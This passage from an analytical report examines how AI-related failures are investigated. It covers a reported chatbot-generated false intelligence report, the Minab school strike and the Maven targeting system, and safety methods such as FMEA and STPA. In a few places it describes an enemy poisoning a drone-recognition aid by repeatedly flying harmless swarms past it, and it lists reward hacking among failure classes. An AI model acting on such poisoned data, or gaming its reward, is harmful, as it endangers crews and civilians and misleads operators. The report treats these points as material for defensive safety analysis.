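The second step also depends on the two signs being independent. A broken download could upset the rankings and erase the record of where the data came from. If provenance fails in 20 per cent rather than 2 per cent of innocent weeks with an anomaly, the failure is only twice as likely under attack, and the probability rises from 11 to only 20 per cent. An investigator who still multiplied the odds by 20 would be far too confident.

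Provenance records that show nothing wrong lower the probability of an attack only from 11 to 7 per cent, because in this example 60 per cent of attacks leave no trace in them.

A navy could estimate some of these figures. It could count innocent anomalies in ordinary weeks and stage attacks to estimate how often real attacks cause anomalies, although a real enemy may be subtler than the staff who stage them. It is much harder to estimate how often attacks happen, because nobody counts the ones that went unnoticed. When both signs are present, the probability of an attack is 19 per cent if attacks affect one week in 1,000 and 96 per cent if they affect one in ten. Investigators should therefore report the probability for several assumed attack rates.

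### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

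The analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

None of this is officially established. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Later retellings add details. Business Today places the analyst in Hawaii and says commanders authorised the interception, whereas in Ynetnews' version only the original information came from the command in Hawaii.

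#### Was it a fabrication?

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, and that may well be right, but the published facts also fit other explanations. The chatbot might have misread a manifest entry for a part with both civilian and nuclear uses. A document in the government's files might have been wrong, or someone might have forged it to provoke an incident. Neither Ynetnews nor The Maritime Executive mentions a check for tampering. An attack seems less likely than an ordinary error, since chatbots often make mistakes without any tampering, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

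The second and third checks could distinguish these explanations. Investigators could ask the same chatbot the analyst's question many times with the same documents, and then remove the documents one at a time. If the nuclear claim disappears whenever a particular document is missing, that document is probably its source, and investigators can find out who wrote it. If no document supports the claim, the chatbot probably invented it. Investigators could also compare the manifest with the records of the port where the ship was loaded.

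To do all of this, investigators need a saved copy of the conversation and access to the same version of the chatbot. Ynetnews reported that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial or government product. A commercial supplier might have replaced the model within months.

#### Two different human errors

Business Today attributes the near miss partly to automation bias. That may describe the analyst, who passed on the chatbot's conclusion, but it fits the commanders less well, because they may not have known that AI had produced the content. They trusted a familiar kind of document, in which the second use of AI had made the finding look like any other. Training commanders to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped, but a rule that every claim in a report must link to its source might have.

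The late re-examination prevented a boarding, but the accounts don't include the reason for it. The military has a safeguard that worked if officials always re-examine intelligence before such an operation, but other false reports may have got through if somebody merely happened to have doubts. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

### The Minab school strike

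On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while a local prosecutor later counted 156 dead. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. This figure is the most reliable because Airwars checked the official list against independent sources.

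The building was also visibly separate from the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Washington Post (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school had its own website.

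The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, though the US had not formally admitted it by June. The weapon was a Tomahawk, according to Just Security, and no other country in the war is known to have them. Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of missile fragments in front of the ruined school, but these are weaker evidence because CNN could not confirm that the fragments came from there (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). President Trump later suggested, without giving evidence, that the images might be AI-generated. The case doesn't depend on the photographs, because a preliminary US assessment also found the US at fault, according to an official cited by Michigan Public (2026).

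#### What officials have told reporters

The account of how the school became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst recorded the change in a tool with no link to the official target database, and nobody updated the database in later reviews.

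CNN's sources say that senior commanders also bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that an enemy altered the database. The entry was once correct, because the school building used to be inside the base, and outdated entries are common. The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Innocent error was therefore likely before any investigation began. Investigators should still check the entry's edit history in case someone removed a correction, but they would need strong evidence to conclude that the cause was sabotage rather than neglect.

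#### The disputed part played by AI

CENTCOM planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and recommends targets. The system incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said in March that people were at fault for the school strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Officials quoted by The New York Times also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

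According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that identifying such deficiencies wasn't its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

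These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The error began with an old record, which supports the officials who blamed people. A separate question is whether Maven recommended the school, and Bloomberg reported that it did, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* correctly notes that the reporting doesn't establish that AI decided on the attack by itself. Software that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if its users expect a safeguard it doesn't have.

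The claim of overreliance is harder to reconcile with CNN's account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, the platform used to develop targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. If officers saw an alert about the school and overrode it, they weren't misled by the lack of a warning. Both accounts could be true if the commanders who received the warnings were not the staff who relied on Maven, or if the alerts covered the data in general and staff expected more specific ones. Investigators should be able to determine from the logs which alerts appeared, on whose screens, and how each person responded.

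Investigators could help settle the rest with a replay, giving planners who don't know the sites the data as they stood on 28 February, with and without Maven's recommendations. If the school stays on the list either way, the recommendation wasn't necessary for its selection. That still wouldn't show whether AI contributed by speeding up the campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but planners may have prepared many of them earlier, so the total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. It is plausible but unproven that a slower process would have saved the school.

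#### An investigation with missing steps

The US military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports that the first two stages finished within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources say that CENTCOM restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from them. A US official told CNN instead that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that an independent body had to conduct it.

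The official's point about independence is reasonable, because the DIA would have been reviewing a failure that involved its own data. But someone outside the agency could have led the inquiry while DIA analysts supplied evidence. One of Cohen's sources says both could have gone ahead at once. According to members of Congress, the investigator submitted a first version of the report to CENTCOM in April. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October.

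### How the choice of root cause moves the blame

As with the miscoded sepsis records, investigators can defend more than one root cause for the Minab strike.

| Where the investigator stops | Condition to correct | Who answers for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The target database still listed a naval facility | Analysts who maintain it | Recheck old entries |
| Software | Maven didn't stop a target based on stale data | Palantir, or the officials who specified the software | Add automatic checks |
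| Operator | Commanders went ahead despite warnings | Those commanders | Discipline, or a rule against overriding warnings |
| Institution | Separate databases, too little time and cuts in civilian-protection staff | Pentagon leaders | Connect the databases, restore the staff and allow more time |

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) distinguishes bad information from bad systems and traces the Minab failure no further than the data. He reasons that a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. The distinction is useful because stale intelligence and an unreliable model need different fixes. But he assumes that the person would have consulted only the database. Someone with an hour and a recent satellite image might well have noticed the playground.

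Santoro also attributes the failure of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan to incomplete and inconsistently coded hospital records. That explanation blames the hospital rather than the developer, but researchers later found signs of leakage there, which suggest the fault was in the model's design.

The wording of a news summary can shift responsibility for an error. Ynetnews' account of the cargo ship says a chatbot misidentified the material, while The Straits Times' summary says an analyst did. Both descriptions are defensible, but the first suggests replacing the chatbot and the second suggests retraining the analyst. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* includes complaints from experienced intelligence officials that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. If they are right, the mistake might happen again under the same deadline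 even with a new chatbot and a retrained analyst.

Investigators also need to know the cause to judge whether a remedy is likely to work. After the strike, CENTCOM tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Automatic checks could help if the main problem was that nobody compared the database with recent images. They would do little if commanders ignored warnings they already had, and could make matters worse if staff already trusted the software to catch everything.

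### Why accidents seldom have a single root

System-safety researchers such as Leveson object to the search for a root cause because an accident usually requires several conditions at once. At Minab, the old entry was dangerous only because the 2019 note didn't reach the database and nobody stopped the strike later. None of these conditions is more of a root cause than the others. An investigator who traces the chain backwards may simply stop at the first person who broke a rule or the last point where a repair is easy.

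Investigators also cannot divide the blame into percentages. Suppose that 20 targets are based on stale entries that would each lead to a wrongful strike, and that careful vetting would catch 16 of them. If planners skip the vetting, all 20 strikes go ahead. Correct entries would have prevented 100 per cent of these strikes, and vetting would have prevented 80 per cent. These shares add up to 180 per cent because either measure alone would have prevented the same 16 strikes.

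The example also shows how one safeguard can hide the need for another. While vetting works, stale entries cause only four wrongful strikes, so updating the database may seem a low priority. When a war starts and planners skip the vetting, the number rises to 20, although the database is no worse. The Decoder reports that the US has an optional vetting process of this kind, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the strikes on Iran. If investigators blamed only the missing vetting, the stale entries would still be in the database in the next emergency.

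When an accident has many causes spread over years, officials can use its complexity to avoid answering for their own part. A US official told CNN that the Minab inquiry was delayed partly because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That may be true, but the Pentagon could still publish what it already knows about the warnings and who overrode them.

Investigators can avoid this problem by treating cause and responsibility as separate questions. To explain the accident, they should list every contributing condition and the evidence for each. To decide who is responsible, they should ask who had a duty to act, enough information to see the danger, and the power to stop it. Under the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch points out, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An outdated database may help explain the commanders' mistake, but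 it doesn't remove that duty, especially if they had been told the data were old.

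## How is a taxonomy used to analyse a particular system?

Engineers use a taxonomy as a set of prompts when they analyse a system before it enters service because, unlike investigators, they have no accident to trace back to its causes. They take one function of the system, go through the listed failure modes, and ask what each would look like in that function and what could cause it.

### An FMEA for one hospital alert

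Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) records the answers in a table. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes it as a long-standing reliability method that engineers have used on projects such as the space shuttle. People who know the system and people who know the method do the analysis together and repeat it as the design develops.

The invented example below covers one function of a sepsis tool, which is to alert a nurse early enough for treatment to start sooner than it otherwise would.

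| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How staff could detect it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients set off no alert | The laboratory changes its unit for lactate, so high readings look low | Treatment starts late, and a patient may die | The daily number of alerts falls | The software rejects readings without the expected unit |
| A patient without sepsis sets off an alert | The threshold is too low for the ward | A nurse loses several minutes | Blood tests come back normal | The hospital sets a threshold for each ward |
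| The alert comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics | The model uses those orders as an input | The tool gives no benefit | An analyst compares the times of alerts and orders | Developers remove the orders from the inputs |
| A nurse doesn't answer a correct alert | The nurse has too many patients and alerts | Treatment starts late, and a patient may die | The software logs unanswered alerts | After 15 minutes, the alert goes to a second nurse |

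A team using the Navy's twelve modes would identify three of these rows. Missing and false alerts are skewed recommendations, and the unanswered alert is an operator ignoring the system. No mode on the list covers correct advice that arrives too late, although late alerts were a main weakness of Epic's tool in Houston.

Each row needs a specific cause because the choice of control depends on the cause. If the tool misses patients because clerks mislabelled its training records, checking the lactate unit won't help. A complete table would therefore have several rows for the first mode alone.

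### The risk priority number

Few teams can fix everything at once, so many rate each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A high detection rating means that staff are unlikely to notice the problem in time.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing alerts | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
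| False alerts | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Late alerts | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |
| Unanswered alerts | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

The first two rows get the same number, although one failure can kill a patient and the other wastes a nurse's time. This happens because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Ties are also common, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products.

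Small disagreements about ratings can change the order. If the team raises the detection rating for false alerts from 5 to 6, their number rises to 72 and they move ahead of the missing alerts. If it also raises the detection rating for missing alerts from 3 to 4, their number becomes 80 and they move back in front.

It is safer to require a control for every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, and to rank only the rest. The team should also replace ratings with measurements where it can. For example, a hospital can count its false alerts from the log instead of guessing a rating for them.

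### A version of FMEA for AI

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. It lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, signals that reveal it, and engineering controls. For miscalibration, the signals include confident errors, and the controls include letting the model abstain or pass the case to a person.

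They also assign each mode to one or more of four levels. The first is a technical component, such as the model or its data. The second is the working loop of an AI agent (software that plans and takes actions), where mistakes include skipping a check. The third is the agent's conduct, such as exceeding its authority. The fourth is the network of agents and how people govern it.

Unlike the hospital table, this one has no column for effects and no risk score. That makes sense for a general list, because the effect of an overconfident answer depends on who receives it. But a hospital would have to add the effects before it could decide what to fix first.

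The list also lacks any mode for a person who ignores, misreads or overtrusts advice, a gap that matters for decision support. None of its 12 modes covers this, whereas five of the Navy's modes concern operators. Pan and colleagues treat automation bias as a condition that influences whether people catch a technical failure. Several of their modes concern agents that act by themselves or work in groups, which many advisory tools don't do. A hospital could combine this list's detection signals with the Navy's operator modes.

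#### Multiplying probability by harm

Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure of risk,

*R* ≈ P(violation) × E[severity given a violation],

where a violation is a breach of a safety requirement and E means the average. This looks like the risk priority number but avoids its main fault, because it multiplies quantities instead of ranks. If severity has a consistent unit, such as days of extra hospital stay, two equal risks really do mean equal expected harm.

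The average harm per violation is hard to estimate because, as Pan and colleagues note, most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 violations do 1 unit of harm and the other does 10,000. The average is then about 11 units. A team that records 200 violations has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophic one, in which case it would estimate the average as 1 unit.

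The AI version of FMEA is still a proposal. The paper's three case studies cover self-driving cars that dropped out of autonomous mode, a laboratory test of a classifier, and a simulation of how perception errors spread. These studies illustrate statistical methods and don't show whether the new table would find failures that an ordinary FMEA would miss.

### How many combinations are there?

To be thorough, an analyst could check every cause against every function. Nagy and Miller calculate that 31 root causes and "at least 15 functions" of a weapon give at least 465 combinations. Their table lists only 13 functions, from transport and storage to final detonation, which would give 403 combinations.

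Both counts leave out causes that do harm together, and this omission matters more than the difference between the counts. The 31 causes form 465 possible pairs (31 × 30 ÷ 2), which matches the first total only by coincidence. Considering each pair for every function gives 6,975 combinations for 15 functions and 6,045 for 13. At 15 minutes per combination, an analyst would need about 100 hours for the 403 with single causes and about 1,500 hours for the 6,045 with pairs.

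Two causes can also occur in different functions, as when bad data cause a navigation error and an overloaded operator approves the target. With these cases included, the 403 combinations form 81,003 pairs.

Pairs of causes matter because analysts often rate one cause on the assumption that another is absent. Suppose a ship's decision aid ranks unusual drones too low because its training data contained none. An analyst might call this a modest risk because the crew checks the ranking. The analyst might also accept that some attacks will come too fast for the crew to check, because the aid is usually right. Each rating relies on a safeguard that the other cause removes, so both safeguards fail if unusual drones attack quickly.

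Analysts can cut the number by leaving out functions without learned software. Nagy and Miller suggest that machine learning could support navigation, target recognition and obstacle avoidance. If a weapon used it for only those three, analysts would have to check 93 single causes and 1,395 pairs of causes within the same function. That is still a lot of work, and most of the pairs would be harmless. It is more practical to write a few realistic scenarios and look for causes that occur together in them.

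### Three scenarios in air and missile defence

A student team advised by Johnson took this approach in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management Aids* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021). The team divided an engagement into sensing a threat, communicating about it, engaging it and checking whether it has been destroyed, then looked for failures in three scenarios.

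In the first scenario, a missile suspected of carrying a nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the AI recommends a response that differs from the crew's standing plans. In the second, a destroyer's AI aid has encountered many harmless drone swarms and fails to recognise a small hostile one. In the third, an AI at a higher headquarters favours dealing with enemy bombers, while the aid at a local airfield chooses to deal with their cruise missiles.

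The team's comparison table lists 29 failure modes and marks each with one or more of four types. A recount gives these totals.

| Scenario | Failure modes | Operational | AI programming | Human–machine | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | 13 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ship under drone attack | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Airfield defence | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 29 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

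Seven of the 29 modes identified from the scenarios involve a recommendation, an update or a decision that comes too late, a kind of failure missing from the Navy's general list of twelve modes.

The table also has gaps. It lists no human–machine failures for the ship scenario, although a crew that saw the swarm approaching and trusted the aid's silence would be part of the accident. The two modes marked adversarial are a leak of training data to the enemy and outdated data on enemy forces, though the second needn't involve an attack. In the text, Cruz and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which an enemy repeatedly flies harmless swarms past a ship to teach its aid to ignore them and then sends an armed one. The table has no row for this attack, and the nearest entry, for meaningless patterns in the data, is marked only as a programming failure.

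A separate list of hazards common to all computer systems includes network attacks and insiders. The two adversarial marks therefore reflect how the team organised its work and can't be used to estimate how often attacks would occur.

#### What the risk ratings are worth

The team rated the likelihood and impact of each failure on five-level scales. It followed a NIST framework for managing security and privacy risks in information systems, which wasn't written for weapon safety. Because the aids were hypothetical, the team called the risks "unquantifiable" and relied on its members' experience. Two of the five worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine officer, so the team had relevant expertise but no failure records to check its judgement against.

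Averaging the ratings gave the first scenario a moderate overall risk and the other two a high one, so the scenario with a suspected nuclear missile scored lower than the one with a drone swarm. An average is a poor summary here because several minor risks lower the score without making a critical risk any less dangerous to a ship or a city.

The rating for user error is especially doubtful. The team considers such error highly likely but rates its impact as minor because the AI will be making the recommendations. In decision support, however, the user decides what to do with a recommendation, so accepting a bad one can be as harmful as the advice itself. Experiments with doctors have found that people often accept wrong advice.

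In the study's missile scenario, the team rates a user's failure to decide in time as both highly likely and critical. The team also discusses the USS *Vincennes*, a warship that shot down a civilian airliner and killed everyone on board. According to an analysis the team cites, overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface kept the crew from preventing the shootdown.

Other ratings contradict one another. In the missile scenario, the AI's failure to update an urgent recommendation is rated a low risk under one heading and a high risk under another. The conclusion first describes conflicting advice from two AI systems as improbable, then rates its likelihood as medium-high. An agency that wanted to use such ratings could have a second team rate the same failures without seeing the first team's answers. If the two teams rank the failures very differently, the agency should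 not use either ranking to decide what to fix.

The proposed remedies also vary in how specific they are. Daily practices such as keeping backups are specific enough to check, but the remedy for 18 entries is "programming", which amounts to telling developers to avoid mistakes. A useful remedy would give developers something to test, such as a requirement that the aid warn the crew whenever a swarm is smaller than any in its training data.

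### Interdependence analysis

Nagy and Miller propose interdependence analysis to examine how a person and a machine depend on each other. The analyst breaks a job into tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and uses colours to show how well each performer, human or machine, can supply each ability. Green means the performer can do the task, and yellow means it is not perfectly reliable. Orange means it has some ability but not enough, and red means it has none.

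The analyst then looks for different ways to complete each task. If only one performer can complete it, the task is a single point of failure. If a second performer can help, the analyst asks whether each can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

In Nagy and Miller's example, robots deliver packages and a learned vision model identifies the recipient. Nagy and Sivapragasam use a similar scenario in which the packages are hazardous and delivery to the wrong person would be catastrophic. A user who can see the recipient through the robot's camera and cancel the delivery provides a second path. The function then counts as less autonomous and may not need the code check. Nagy and Miller add that such a check may be impossible in other systems, in which case evaluators may have to accept the risk.

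The same questions expose a weakness in a sepsis alert.

| Question | When an alert appears | When no alert appears |
|---|---|---|
| Can the nurse observe the tool's work? | The screen shows the score and the readings behind it | The nurse sees nothing, whether the patient is well or the tool has failed |
| Can the nurse predict what it will do? | Past alerts give some idea of how often it is right | Only if the nurse knows which patients it tends to miss |
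| Can the nurse direct it? | The nurse can dismiss the alert or call a doctor | The nurse could correct a reading and ask for a new score, but has no reason to |

A hospital could improve the right-hand column by showing, for every patient, when the tool last calculated a score and which readings were missing.

Nagy and Miller say the method does "not completely" solve the problem of certifying learned software. They call the colours subjective and warn evaluators not to expect every system to be as well developed as the one in their example. A bigger weakness is that the analysis shows whether a person *could* step in, not whether they will. Nagy and Miller conclude that one algorithm has fairly low criticality partly because its users can view the output and rerun it. This assumes users will notice when the output is wrong, which an evaluator should test by giving them some wrong outputs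 and counting how many they catch.

#### Following one failure in both directions

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use a related method in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*. They draw the steps that the person and the machine each take, mark every point where information passes between them, and apply a list of failure modes to each exchange.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based it on an incident in 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. They trace this failure back to its possible causes, which are unfamiliar data and a landing order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.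 They also trace it forward to its possible effects, and find that the controller might follow the advice without understanding it or stop looking at the aid.

Training controllers to trust the aid would help with the second of these two reactions but make the first worse. Making the advice steadier and simpler would help with both.

### Starting from unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm people want to prevent. Leveson and John Thomas developed it, and engineers in many safety-critical fields have since adopted it, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024).

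1. The analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For a sepsis tool, the loss is a patient's death and the hazard is a septic patient without treatment.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For every control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
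4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about and write requirements to prevent it.

The third step might give these results for the sepsis tool.

| Control action | Omitted | Taken | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alerts a nurse | A septic patient gets no alert | False alerts keep the nurse from a septic patient | The alert follows the treatment | The alert disappears before the nurse sees it |
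| The software mutes repeat alerts | Repeats wear out the staff | The mute follows a false early alert | The mute begins just as the patient gets worse | The mute lasts eight hours and hides a timely alert |
| A doctor orders antibiotics | A septic patient gets none | A patient without sepsis gets them | The order comes hours late | The course ends before the infection clears |

STPA is useful in cases like the eight-hour mute. The model calculates the right score and the mute works as designed, yet a septic patient gets no timely warning. An FMEA of how the mute could break would miss this problem. STPA leads to a requirement, such as ending the mute if the patient's score rises sharply.

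Pan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed when considered on its own.

STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so a hospital that listed 40 unsafe control actions would still have to decide which to deal with first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of risks.

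#### Comparing the methods

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes applying both methods to the development of text-to-image software, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The lead researcher carried out three analyses with each method, at three different scopes. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so the methods took about the same effort. But because the same person led all six analyses, ideas from one could easily have carried over to the next, which makes this a weak test of which method finds more. A stronger test would need separate teams to analyse the same system and other experts to judge their findings without knowing which method produced them.

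The paper also warns that the choice of scope can change the results drastically. This applies to the muted alert, where an FMEA team would probably find the problem if it defined the function as "hide repeat alerts without hiding new information". STPA's advantage may come partly from making analysts look at the whole system, which a careful FMEA team can also do.

Researchers have also extended STPA for learned software. *From Silos to Systems* argues that STPA must be adapted for AI because the same step may require different questions for a simple linear model and for an opaque generative one. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, which adds the development process and the inner functions of the model to the control diagram. In a comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. The paper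 acknowledges that this result is unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions gives analysts more to find. The comparison doesn't show that the additional hazards were serious, or how either method compares with FMEA.

A hospital with limited time could reasonably use STPA on the whole alert process first and then FMEA on the parts that matter most. No study described here has tested that combination.

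### Four safety strategies

Once analysts know what could go wrong, they have to choose a response. Johnson and colleagues group the options into four strategies. The middle column below summarises the methods on their project poster, and the last two columns match them to root causes on the Navy's list.

| Strategy | Methods | Causes it can address | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Models that designers can interpret; removing inputs that don't cause the outcome | Biased data with misleading cues; some overfitting | Wrong operating data; overloaded operators; stolen passwords |
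| Safety reserves | Checking that training data are accurate and sufficient; more time for training and validation | Mislabelled, incomplete or unrepresentative data; too little validation | Conditions that change after deployment; deception by an enemy |
| Safe failure | Manual override; explanations; metacognition | Unfamiliar or faulty operating data that the system can recognise | Errors that look normal to the system; events too fast for a handover |
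| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation | Too little operator training; misuse; gradual changes in the data | A wrong cost function, unless someone has the authority to change the model |

Removing non-causal inputs would deal with the printed mark that revealed which hospital a chest scan came from. It wouldn't correct the wrong labels in the pneumonia records, which the model would still learn from. Developers also have to know which inputs are causal, and that is often what they hope to learn from the data.

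"Safety reserves" usually means a margin, as when engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. A stricter threshold would be closer to this than checking the data, which is valuable but doesn't provide a margin. If an aid may overstate a ship's chance of survival by up to 10 percentage points and the captain wants at least 80 per cent, the crew can require a forecast of at least 90 per cent. This works only if the error has a known limit, which it doesn't when the swarm is unlike any in the training data or an enemy has tampered with the model.

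#### Metacognition

Metacognition, the self-monitoring that Johnson proposes for decision aids, falls under safe failure because it is meant to hand over to a person before bad advice does harm. A decision aid for drone swarms might compare each swarm with its training data, check whether its radar and camera agree, and switch to manual operation if either check fails.

Suppose an aid gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 engagements. Its monitor flags 35 of those 50, but it also flags 95 of the 950 in which the advice is right. The crew handles the 130 flagged engagements alone and follows the aid in the rest, where 15 errors remain. If the crew errs in a share *x* of the flagged engagements, the total is 15 + 130*x* errors. Handing over the flagged engagements therefore reduces errors from the original 50 only if *x* is below about 27 per cent. The flagged engagements are likely to be hard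 ones, so a crew that is wrong in only 10 per cent of ordinary engagements might still exceed that limit.

The monitor can also fail for the same reason as the aid. If both were trained on the same poisoned records, the monitor may not flag an enemy's drones as unusual. The lack of a warning could then make the crew more confident in the wrong advice. A monitor is more useful if it relies on something separate, such as a different sensor or a simple rule that an engineer can read.

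Procedural safeguards cover some of what the other strategies miss, because an audit can catch a change that nobody foresaw during design. But these safeguards take time, and people under pressure may skip them, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

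## Do other taxonomies draw the same lines, and how well do they work?

Most other taxonomies classify failures differently from the Navy's because their designers were answering different questions. A security team wants to know whether somebody attacked the system, while a hospital analyst wants to know which alert to repair. The same failure can therefore be classified differently in each scheme, and the remedy sometimes depends on the class.

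### What each scheme asks first

Siva Kumar and colleagues (2019) divide failures by whether an adversary caused them. They list eleven kinds of attack and six unintentional failures: reward hacking (the system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted), harmful side effects, distribution shift, unaltered inputs that happen to fool the model, common corruptions such as noisy or tilted images, and incomplete testing. They took the entries from research papers, then revised the catalogue after trying it out with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. None of the 17 entries covers a user who ignores, misreads or overtrusts good software.

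In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask whether the product worked at all and, if not, at what stage it went wrong. They started with a repository of more than 800 AI controversies, crowdsourced from journalists, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They tagged these cases over several rounds and merged the tags into four classes.

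| Class | Subclasses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Researchers claim to infer criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | Idaho sets disability benefits with a formula built on data so poor that the state had discarded two-thirds of the records |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness; adversarial attack; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police use unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face-recognition searches |
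| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | A start-up advertises AI bookkeeping that accountants mostly do by hand |

The Navy's taxonomy has no categories like those in the top and bottom rows. It assumes that the task is possible and that the buyer knows what the software can do.

Raji and colleagues also classify some operator errors as product failures. The Las Vegas officers chose the bad photographs, but Raji and colleagues fault the product for accepting them without a warning. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results. Raji and colleagues count this as a missing safety feature, whereas an investigator using the Navy's list might record that operators trusted the system too much. Giving the officials the power to overrule the formula, as Raji and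 colleagues' category suggests, seems more likely to help than training them, as the Navy's suggests.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) starts with what hospital staff observed. The team conducted 92 interviews at five healthcare organisations, surveyed experts, and searched alert logs for unexplained jumps and drops, which produced 68 usable cases from 14 US sites. In one malfunction the team had described earlier, a hospital changed the internal code for the heart drug amiodarone. An alert that recommended thyroid tests for people on the drug still checked for the old code, so it stopped appearing for new patients.

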